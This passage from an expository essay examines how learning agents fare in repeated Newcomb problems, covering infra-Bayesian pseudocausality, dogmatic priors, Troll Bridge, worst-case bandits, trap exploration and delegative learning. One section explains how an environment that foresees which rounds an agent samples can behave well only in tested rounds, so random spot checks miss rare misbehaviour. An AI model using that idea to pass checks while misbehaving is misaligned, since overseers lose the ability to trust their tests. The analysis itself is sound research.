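The wrongly forecast rounds contribute 10*k*(1 − ε)^*k*/*n* to the mean loss. Each additional wrong forecast adds a bad round but reduces the probability that none of them is refuted. The contribution is largest when *k* is about 1/ε. The probability that none is refuted is then about 0.37, so the contribution is at most about 3.7/(ε*n*). Playing ten times as many rounds reduces this limit to a tenth.

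The whole formula gives these guarantees for ε = 0.01:

| Rounds | Wrong forecasts in the worst case | Average guaranteed by one-boxing on a full box | Average guaranteed by two-boxing on a full box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.96 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 88 | 7.32 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 44 | 9.85 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1 |

In the last row, wrong forecasts no longer reduce the guarantee. They also remove some of the ordinary loss from correctly forecast rounds, and after about 9/ε rounds this outweighs the harm they do. That takes about 90,000 rounds if the predictor makes one mistake in 10,000, and it never happens if the predictor makes none.

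These figures show when a patient agent has reason to one-box on a full box, not how quickly an algorithm would learn to do it. A learner that keeps separate averages for full and empty boxes would never learn it, because it would find that a full box yields 11 for two-boxing and 10 for one-boxing. One-boxing is better because it makes full boxes a hundred times as common. To discover this, the agent has to connect how often it sees a full box with what it does when it sees one.

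The predictor must also make the right kind of mistake. Suppose it sometimes leaves the box empty for agents that would one-box on seeing it full, but never fills it for agents that would two-box. If the predictor wrongly expects an agent to two-box on a full box, the agent still never sees one, so it cannot show that the prediction is wrong.

An agent that plays only once could instead give contradictions a higher value. If a contradiction has value *N*, one-boxing on a full box guarantees 0.01*N* + 0.99 under the wrong forecast, so the wrong forecast is no worse than the right one when *N* is at least 901. With an infinite value, any positive chance of a contradiction would be enough. But such an agent is also more inclined to do whatever is unlikely under its hypotheses, just to contradict them. A higher value also doesn't help if the predictor never errs, because the agent then can't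 reach a contradiction.

### Adding noise on purpose

Kosoy described two ways to deal with a predictor that never errs, and told AXRP that both were "a little hacky". One is to give situations that never happen an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. This works but makes the mathematics much more complicated.

The other is to make the agent's own behaviour slightly random. The host, Daniel Filan, doubted that this would help, because a predictor that expects two-boxing on a full box will show the agent an empty one, so what the agent might do at random with a full one seems irrelevant. Kosoy replied that the agent's hypothesis distinguishes its intention from its action. The predictor forecasts the intention, a biased coin then occasionally reverses the agent's choice, and whether the box is full depends on the resulting choice.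 If the predictor wrongly expects an intention to two-box, a reversal still produces a full box, and what the agent then does will not match the forecast.

The random actions slightly reduce the agent's reward. Learning algorithms often need such actions anyway, and Kosoy thought this might justify the solution, though she saw no deep philosophical reason for it. The solution also requires a predictor that takes the coin into account. If the real predictor considers only the agent's intention, an agent that intends to two-box when the box is full will still never see a full box.

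### Whether any learner could succeed

In a later discussion, Kosoy leaned towards the view that we shouldn't expect agents to succeed against a predictor that never errs. She argued that when a learner observes something a hypothesis rules out, it has to discard that hypothesis and act on its others. Suppose an agent has become convinced that it will never see a full box. The predictor forecasts what this agent would do if it saw one. The agent would conclude that its hypothesis was false, and might well take both boxes based on its other hypotheses. In that case the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent's conviction turns out to be correct. Kosoy called an agent "too updateless" if it kept to its original policy even after observing something its hypothesis ruled out.

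Another participant expected learning agents to solve such problems despite the difficulties. Kosoy answered that there was "probably a literal impossibility theorem lurking there", but she did not state or prove one.

Such a theorem would have to exclude some very simple learners. Suppose an agent draws one of the four policies before each round, and the predictor foresees the draw. The two policies that one-box on a full box always earn 10, and the other two earn 0 and 1, so the agent can find a best policy after trying each one once. It has no hypothesis about whether full boxes are possible, so it cannot discard one. If the predictor knows only the probabilities of the draw, the agent can still learn, but it has to compare long periods in which it uses different probabilities.

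Kosoy accepts that trial and error over whole policies can work in Newcomb-like problems, but thinks it misses the point because an agent should be able to exploit regularities in the world. The number of policies is also a serious obstacle. If an agent makes ten yes-or-no observations before choosing between two actions, there are 1,024 possible histories and 2^1,024 policies, a number with 309 digits. An agent can usually narrow the search by looking at which of its choices led to a good result, but it can't do this for choices in situations that never arise.

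### A physicalist agent

Kosoy had partly based her view on *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a variant of her theory in which the hypotheses describe the world from the outside, including which programs run in it. After her spouse, Marcus, pointed out that she had mischaracterised this variant, she posted a correction. She now said that pseudocausality is not quite the right condition for a physicalist agent, and that this agent would one-box in a straightforward version of the repeated problem with transparent boxes.

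A physicalist agent can still act differently from an updateless one. In Kosoy's first example, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays ordinary Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the box only if the agent would one-box whichever button it pressed. The agent is not allowed to randomize. An updateless agent one-boxes after either button and earns 10. But a physicalist agent that intends to press A may think of the agent that pressed B as "not really me", and therefore as unpredictable. It then can't count on its own one-boxing to fill the box, so it might two-box and earn 1.

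In her second example, the agent sees a light before it presses a button. The light could be green or red, but it is always red. The predictor fills the box if the agent would one-box after seeing green and pressing either A or B. An updateless agent would one-box after green, so it finds the box full. Since the light is red, it takes both boxes and earns 11. A physicalist agent that remembered seeing green would decide that it needed to revise all its assumptions about the world. It might therefore two-box after green as well as after red, and earn only 1.

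The first agent can at least press each button in different rounds and record what it does afterwards, whereas the second agent cannot make the light turn green. Even for the first agent, though, the prediction depends on what the agent would have done in the same round if it had pressed the other button.

### Is the learner or the problem at fault?

Kosoy thinks pseudocausality should be part of what makes a decision problem fair. She points to Yudkowsky's example of an agent that chooses among its options alphabetically. Some problems reward this agent, but that doesn't make other ways of choosing irrational. She admits that, under her condition, an agent may not be content with its own way of deciding. If it knew it was about to face the transparent problem, it would want to turn itself into an agent that one-boxes on a full box. She would accept this because she thinks it is more important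 that agents can learn. When she spoke to AXRP in 2021, she was less certain and said only that the condition might be good enough.

The transparent problem seems fair by Yudkowsky's own standard, since the predictor treats all agents that would one-box on a full box alike. An agent that knows the rules can simply resolve to one-box, but learning the rules from play is difficult. One critic saw the failure as a sign that the infra-Bayesian approach studies which actions look good across a probability distribution, when it should study what logically causes a program to succeed. Kosoy granted some truth in this, but replied that an agent's beliefs have to take a form it can learn and can't be a "god-given system of logical relationships".

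Her reply is stronger for some problems than for others. If there are four policies and the predictor foresees which one the learner has drawn, never finding the full box is the learner's own failure. The same is true when the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, provided the learner is patient and has a hypothesis that connects its policy with how often the box is full. The failure is harder to blame on the learner when the decisive choice is one of a thousand in its policy and the situation that calls for it never arises. Pseudocausality excludes all problems in which no wrong forecast can be refuted, including the small ones that can be solved by trial and error. Kosoy leaves room for a weaker fairness condition, and the physicalist agent's success with transparent boxes is a good reason to look for one.

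## When distrust of the predictor prevents learning

An agent that has only a few policies to choose from can find the best one by trying each of them, but only if it is willing to try. Suppose an agent has always two-boxed, earning 1 a round, and has 1,000 rounds left. If the predictor is honest, it will fill the opaque box whenever the agent one-boxes, so switching to one-boxing gains 9 a round, or 9,000 in all. If the predictor is dishonest, the agent's first one-boxing choice will cost it 100,000. When the agent thinks the predictor is dishonest with probability *q*, switching is worth

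9,000(1 − *q*) − 100,000*q*,

which is negative if *q* is above about 0.083.

Suppose the predictor is honest, and let *q* be the probability an agent assigns to its being dishonest. An agent with *q* at 0.05 expects to gain 3,550 by switching, so it one-boxes, finds the box full and earns 10 a round from then on. An agent with *q* at 0.1 expects to lose 1,900 by switching, so it keeps two-boxing. Honest and dishonest predictors treat a two-boxer the same way, so nothing this agent sees will change *q*, and it ends the game with 1,000 when it could have earned 10,000.

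Waiting makes the agent less willing to switch, because fewer rounds remain in which to benefit. With 100 rounds left, the threshold is below 0.009. If the loss is fixed, a longer game makes the agent more willing to switch. With 10,000 rounds left, it would switch at any *q* below 0.47. But if a dishonest predictor took 100 from the agent in every remaining round, the threshold would be 9/109, again about 0.083, however long the game was.

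This agent is suspicious because of its prior. An agent can also be suspicious because it judges its options by their worst cases, or because it fears that its environment behaves differently exactly when the agent samples it.

### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how completely a prior can prevent exploration. They study AIXI, the idealised agent that considers every computable environment, and scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. For any computable policy π, they construct a punishing environment. It behaves exactly as AIXI's ordinary beliefs would predict for as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the agent first departs from π. A *dogmatic prior* gives this environment most of the weight:

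- punishing environment: 1/(1 + ε)
- ordinary beliefs: ε/(1 + ε)

While the agent follows π, both environments make the same predictions, so these probabilities never change. Departing from π earns 0 in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the other, so its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε.

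In the repeated Newcomb problem, the highest payoff is 11, so an agent that always gets 1 has a scaled reward of about 0.091. Let π be the policy of always two-boxing and let ε be 0.05. The punishing environment then has a probability of about 95%, and one-boxing is worth at most 0.048, so the agent two-boxes forever, even against a predictor that would fill the box for any one-boxer. Its prior does not rule out such a predictor, but the agent never does anything that would reveal it.

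Leike and Hutter give an example in which an agent earns 1 for every bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. The agent's estimate of what its own policy earns still converges to the truth, but it does not learn what other policies would earn. This does not happen to an agent that cares only about the next reward, because it ignores the threat of later punishment.

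These priors are compatible with AIXI's usual preference for simple environments, although they look contrived because a special rule for one action should make an environment more complicated. A simple environment here is one with a short program, and program length depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter construct a language in which the punishing environment has a short program. Programs from an ordinary language need only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to run in the new one, which is 5 bits when ε is 0.05. Translating in the other direction takes more, but the only parts specific to the dogma are descriptions of π and ε, and "always two-box" is a short policy. Requiring both translations to be short would therefore not exclude such languages.

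They regard these languages as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The choice of language matters much less for an agent that only predicts, because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant, whereas an agent that acts can avoid the observations that would correct it. The theorem shows that updating on evidence will not repair a dogmatic prior, but it does not show that sensible priors are dogmatic. The opening example is more troubling, because a 10% suspicion of the predictor is not an eccentric belief.

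### Troll Bridge

The post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that refuses to take a safe action, no matter what its prior is. The agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay where it is for 0. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.

The agent is certain of everything it can prove. If it is certain that it will not take an action, it takes that action, a rule meant to keep it from being certain about its own choice. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. The agent can then reason as follows:

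1. Suppose I can prove that crossing pays −10.
2. Suppose I cross anyway. Staying has the higher expected payoff, so I can only have crossed because I was certain that I wouldn't.
3. The troll then blows up the bridge, so crossing really does pay −10.

Therefore, if the agent could prove that crossing yields −10, crossing would yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing yields −10, so it stays. It would stay even if losing the bridge meant a loss of only 0.000001, because it is certain of the loss. Yet the bridge would have been safe if the agent had crossed because it expected to gain.

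Exploration does not help if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an experiment. The argument still holds, because an agent with a proof that crossing is bad would cross only for one of the two reasons the troll punishes. *Troll Bridge* also states, without giving the proof, that an agent based on a logical inductor may learn from experience to cross, do so safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then stop when it discovers the argument.

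A simple reinforcement learner cannot discover the argument, but its starting estimate still affects how much it earns. Suppose it explores in 10% of rounds and crosses in half of those. If it starts out expecting crossing to pay well, it crosses safely in the other 90% of rounds and averages 8.5 per round. If it starts out expecting crossing to pay badly, it crosses only when exploring, loses 10 each time, and averages −0.5.

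*Troll Bridge* treats the reinforcement learner's failure as less interesting, because there is nothing wrong with avoiding an action that has gone badly every time. This seems right, since a troll that punishes every experiment leaves the agent no way to learn, and we can therefore infer little about the learner from its failure. The logical agent's failure is harder to excuse, because it stops crossing even after a long record of safe crossings.

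One reader nevertheless found the logical argument sane, because an agent that could cross only by proving something false should stay where it is. The reply in the discussion compared this to chess, where a player has to work out what a move leads to before deciding that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise the player may reject a good move as mad when their own habit of avoiding it is the only reason it looks that way.

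### A worst-case rule

An agent that follows a worst-case rule is suspicious without assigning any probability to a hostile predictor. Besides their Newcomb experiment, Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on two *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and sees the reward from the chosen arm.

In the first problem, each arm gives a reward of 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise. The agent knows only that this probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets the probabilities before every choice. The first arm guarantees an average reward of 0.3 and the second guarantees 0.4, so the agent always chooses the second.

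The agent chooses the second arm. If the first arm always pays at its highest rate and the second at its lowest, this choice loses 0.3 a round compared with the best choice, or 300 over 1,000 rounds. Always choosing the first arm could lose 0.5 a round, so the second arm has the lower worst-case regret. Aryal and colleagues compare their agent with Bayesian agents, each certain that the rates lie at one corner of the allowed range, and some of these choose the first arm. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm, so the experiment mainly shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on its prior, which the ranges do not determine.

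The infra-Bayesian agent would keep choosing the second arm even if it repeatedly saw the first one give higher rewards. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because a hostile mechanism could make the first arm look attractive and lower its payoff once the agent chose it. The same reasoning can keep an agent two-boxing. If the agent accepts only that a one-boxer finds a full box at least 5% of the time, one-boxing guarantees 0.5 and two-boxing guarantees 1. The agent will keep two-boxing however many full boxes it sees, because its hypothesis allows the predictor to change its behaviour at any time.

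The agent is this rigid only because it doesn't consider any more optimistic hypothesis. If it also considered the hypothesis that the box is full at least 80% of the time when it one-boxes, and this was true, an algorithm with low regret would learn to one-box.

### The trap experiment

In the second problem, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. Some worlds are safe, but in risky worlds the better arm also occasionally pays −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is better, but not to whether the world is risky, so it prepares for whichever kind of world is worse. Aryal and colleagues compare it with two types of Bayesian agent. The greedy type chooses the arm with the higher expected payoff. The other uses *Thompson sampling*, which means it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion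 to its current probability, and acts as if it were true.

| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% risky | Thompson sampling, expects 99% risky | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
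| 99% risky | Thompson sampling, expects 1% risky | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% risky | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% risky | Thompson sampling, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent chooses the trapped arm. That arm then averages −9.3, 9.6 less than the safe arm. A median regret of 9.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent typically chose the trap once. In safe worlds, its median regret of 39.6 means it chose the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds, losing 0.4 each time.

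The agent avoids the better arm because it has learned which arm is better. At first, each arm is equally likely to be the trap if the world is risky, so each has a worst-case value of about −4.5. Suppose the agent tries one arm and gets a reward of 1. That arm now has a 70% chance of being the better one, and in a risky world the better arm is the trap. Its worst-case value falls to about −6.4, while the other arm's rises to about −2.6, so the agent switches to the other arm. The agent can learn whether the world is safe only by choosing the better arm, which it hardly ever does again.

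A greedy Bayesian that knows which arm is better avoids that arm once it puts the probability that the world is risky above 4%. The badly informed one starts at 1%, and every round without a catastrophe makes it more confident that the world is safe. It usually changes its mind only after losing 1,000. But no catastrophe occurs in about 37% of 100-round runs, so many of these agents never learn that the world is risky.

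When more than about 6% of worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does better than a Bayesian that expects safety, if we treat the medians as typical losses. This threshold is above 4% because the Bayesian stops after its first catastrophe. The worst-case rule is therefore a good safeguard for an agent that has no idea how common risky worlds are and might badly underestimate them. For an agent with good reason to think that risky worlds are rare, the rule causes large losses that continue for as long as the agent plays.

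### When the environment may know what the agent samples

Kosoy's criterion for learning about mathematics must account for another kind of suspicion. Suppose an agent wants to know how well a policy would do in a million simulated rounds but can run only 50 of them. If it chooses the 50 by a fixed rule, then under a worst-case hypothesis exactly those rounds can go well while all the others go badly. The agent would then learn nothing about the policy from its sample.

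If the agent draws the rounds at random, the bad ones are harder to hide. The table gives the probability that the sample contains none of them:

| Share of bad rounds | 10 samples | 50 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If 10% of rounds are bad and the agent samples 50, it still has a 0.5% chance of seeing only good ones. This is small enough to accept if the agent averages over its own random draws and its possible losses are limited. But Kosoy points out that a low-probability event may still be detectable with enough copies of the agent. Among a million copies, about 5,000 would see only good rounds. If misleading any one copy counted as a failure, failure would be almost certain, so randomizing would not have helped.

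This is one reason why her criterion scores an agent by the most favourable nearby policy. A policy that never makes the unlucky draws differs from the agent's actual policy by only 0.005, so excluding those draws adds a penalty of 0.005, on a scale where the largest loss is 1.

Randomizing also works only if the predictor cannot foresee the draw. An action-reading predictor knows how the agent's coin will land, so it can behave well in just the rounds that the agent tests. Even a very thorough random test gives little evidence about rare misbehaviour. If one bad round in a thousand is enough for a disaster, 100 samples will miss it about nine times out of ten.

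### Data of unknown quality

Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, study a learner who is unsure how reliable her data are. She wants to know which of two equally likely states is true, and she receives *n* signals. Each signal points to the true state with the same unknown probability, from 0.5 (worthless) to 1 (always right). If she maximised her worst-case payoff, she would assume the signals were worthless and ignore them.

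Che and colleagues instead let the learner minimise her worst-case regret relative to someone who knows the quality of the signals. In their main example, regret is the squared difference between the two people's beliefs. After one signal, the informed person assigns the state it points to a probability of 0.5 if the signal is worthless and 1 if it is perfect. By choosing 0.75, the learner keeps her regret at 1/16 in either case and still learns from a signal that may be worthless.

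As the number of signals *n* grows, their worst-case accuracy gets closer to chance. An adversary that wants to maximise her regret makes the signals worthless about half the time and otherwise makes each one right with a probability of roughly 0.5 + 0.8/√*n*. With 100 signals, that probability is 58%, so she can expect about 58 correct signals, compared with 50 by chance. With 10,000 signals, it is 50.8%, or about 5,080 correct signals compared with 5,000. Both excesses are 1.6 standard deviations, so the larger sample is no easier to interpret. Even with unlimited data, she never becomes certain of the state, and her worst-case regret stays above zero.

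The suspicious learner does learn the truth if the quality of the signals is fixed and better than chance, but slowly. Her error shrinks roughly as *e*^(−*k*√*n*) for some constant *k*, while the error of someone who knows the quality shrinks at least as fast as *e*^(−*Dn*) for another constant *D*. Squaring the first expression takes four times as much data, but squaring the second takes only twice as much. In large samples, the suspicious learner always draws weaker conclusions than the evidence supports.

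These results are more encouraging than those for the bandit with the unknown mechanism, but they depend on limits to what the adversary can do. It can make the signals worthless but not systematically misleading, and it must fix their quality before it sees which signals the learner gets. If it could set the quality after seeing those signals, more data would not reduce the learner's worst-case regret.

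An agent that follows a regret rule is also cautious when a test could lose it a lot. In the opening example, switching to one-boxing has a regret of 100,000 if the predictor is dishonest, and not switching has a regret of 9,000 if it is honest. To minimise its worst-case regret, the agent would switch with a probability of only about 0.083.

### When suspicion is justified

Suppose a predictor fills the box for a one-boxer for 1,000 rounds and then uses the agent's trust to take 100,000 from it. The predictor can't do this to a two-boxer, which never trusts it. The one-boxer earns 9,000 more than the two-boxer over those rounds but ends up 91,000 worse off after the loss.

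Past rounds can't reveal a predictor that is waiting to cheat. If the agent initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor will fill the first 1,000 boxes and then cheat, the chance is still 1% after 1,000 full boxes, because an honest predictor would have filled them too. Full boxes are evidence only against manipulators that would have cheated by now, so they may be poor evidence about the next round, especially if the stakes have just risen.

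Suppose the agent can lose 100,000 in any round in which it one-boxes, and that it judges each round by itself. One-boxing gains it 9 if the predictor doesn't betray it, so one-boxing is worthwhile only if the chance of betrayal in that round is below about one in 11,000. If the agent starts as though it had seen one honest round and one betrayal, 1,000 honest rounds lower its estimate only to about one in 1,000. It needs about 11,000 honest rounds before it should trust the predictor. Even that may not be enough if the predictor waits for the best moment to betray, because the calculation assumes that betrayal is equally likely in every round.

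Refusing to one-box can therefore be right, and a remedy that makes every agent trust the predictor would be as bad as no remedy. A good remedy should help the agent tell an honest predictor from a dishonest one, or reduce the agent's losses when it misjudges the predictor.

### Exploring in spite of the prior

The simplest way to overcome a dogmatic prior is to make the agent explore anyway. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as one way to reduce the problem. In the opening example with *q* at 0.1, nine times out of ten such an agent would draw the hypothesis that the predictor is honest and then one-box. It would soon learn the truth, but it would be taking a risk with an expected value of −1,900 under its own probabilities.

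Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that an agent using Thompson sampling comes to act optimally on average if the true environment is among a countable set of hypotheses. This standard of optimality compares the agent with the best it can still do from its current situation. An agent in an inescapable trap can therefore meet it, because it can't do any worse. Leike and Hutter raise this objection to a similar standard and add that BayesExp, an agent which meets that standard, must take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

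Exploration can be wasteful even without traps. In an example from Leike, one arm of a bandit is known to give a reward slightly below 1. One of *n* other arms gives a reward of 1, and the rest give nothing. With 100 other arms, 100 rounds and a known reward of 0.99, an agent that always takes the known arm loses 1 compared with always taking the best arm. An agent using Thompson sampling tries about half the other arms before finding the best one, and loses about 50. Forcing an agent to explore therefore makes sense only if the agent can survive its experiments and what it might find is worth the reward lost in looking.

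### Smaller and reversible tests

Suppose a suspicious agent can first test the predictor in one round at a hundredth of the usual stakes, so that a dishonest predictor takes 1,000 instead of 100,000. If the test goes well, the agent can one-box at full stakes and gain about 9,000. It should then run the test whenever *q* is below about 0.9, up from 0.083 when the test itself was at full stakes.

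This assumes that a dishonest predictor will cheat in a small test. Suppose *q* is 0.2 and the predictor, if dishonest, cheats in half of such tests. One honest result lowers *q* to about 0.11, which is still too high for the agent to switch to one-boxing. A second lowers it to about 0.06, and the agent switches. But a manipulator that waits for higher stakes will pass every small test, so an agent that considers this possibility would not become more trusting.

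Instead of lowering the stakes, the agent can look for actions whose effects it can undo. Leike calls an environment *recoverable* if an agent's earlier mistakes matter less to it the later it switches to the optimal policy. Recoverability is closely related to value-stability. Leike shows that in recoverable environments, under some conditions on discounting, the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss shrinks to zero.

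Whether an environment is recoverable in Leike's sense depends on the agent's patience as well as on the environment. If the predictor always expects the agent to repeat its last choice, a two-boxer that switches to one-boxing finds one empty box and then only full ones. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, that empty box reduces the value of the agent's future by a tenth however late it switches, so the environment is not recoverable. If the agent becomes more patient over time, the effect of one empty box shrinks towards zero.

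An agent must also know which of its actions are reversible. One-boxing with an unfamiliar predictor might be irreversible, and the agent may still need to learn whether it is.

### Asking an adviser

In *delegative learning*, an agent that suspects an irreversible trap leaves the decision to an adviser, such as a person who knows more about the situation. By watching what the adviser does and what happens, the agent can eventually learn to do better than the adviser. This could help if a predictor cheats only at a critical moment, so that earlier rounds give no useful evidence, provided the agent recognises the moment and asks the adviser.

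The adviser must know which actions are traps, or at least reliably avoid them, and the predictor must not have deceived the adviser too. Newcomb's problem adds a difficulty, because the predictor may treat the adviser and the agent differently. If the adviser one-boxes for the agent and finds the box full, the agent learns that the predictor rewards one-boxing by the adviser, but the predictor might still punish the agent for the same choice. The evidence is more useful if the agent makes the choice itself on the adviser's recommendation, but then the agent bears the loss if the adviser is wrong.

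### Ruling out some manipulations

An agent can also learn more easily if it gives little or no weight to some kinds of manipulation. Suppose its prior favours simple environments, and a rule that punishes one-boxing takes 20 extra bits to describe. An environment with that rule is then about a million times less likely under the prior than the same environment without it. With 9,000 to gain, the agent would refuse to one-box only if the possible loss were more than about 9.4 billion. This assumes that the prior's language has no short way to describe the punishment, and Leike and Hutter's construction violates that assumption.

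Real traps also tend to leave other evidence. A predictor that cheats one-boxers may have cheated other agents, and an agent that knows how the predictor works may be able to foresee what it will do. The agent would then learn about the danger without one-boxing. It remains stuck only if one-boxing is the only way to find out whether the predictor cheats.

The agent could go further and exclude all permanent punishments from its hypotheses. Leike and Hutter note that dogmatic priors do not prevent learning if an agent looks ever further ahead and considers only Markov decision processes in which it can always get back to any state. Whatever weights it gives to these processes, it will eventually act optimally in the true one. But if the true environment contains a trap, the agent has no hypothesis that includes it, and so no reason to avoid it.

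Kosoy's criterion for learning about mathematics also excludes some deceptions by assumption. The agent learns from simulated experiments, which she says requires it to trust the reports of the part that runs them. Her criterion therefore counts only what the agent's copies do when they are connected to a genuine simulator. If the agent had to allow for false reports, it could not use its experiments to check whether the simulator was genuine, because the same simulator would supply the results.
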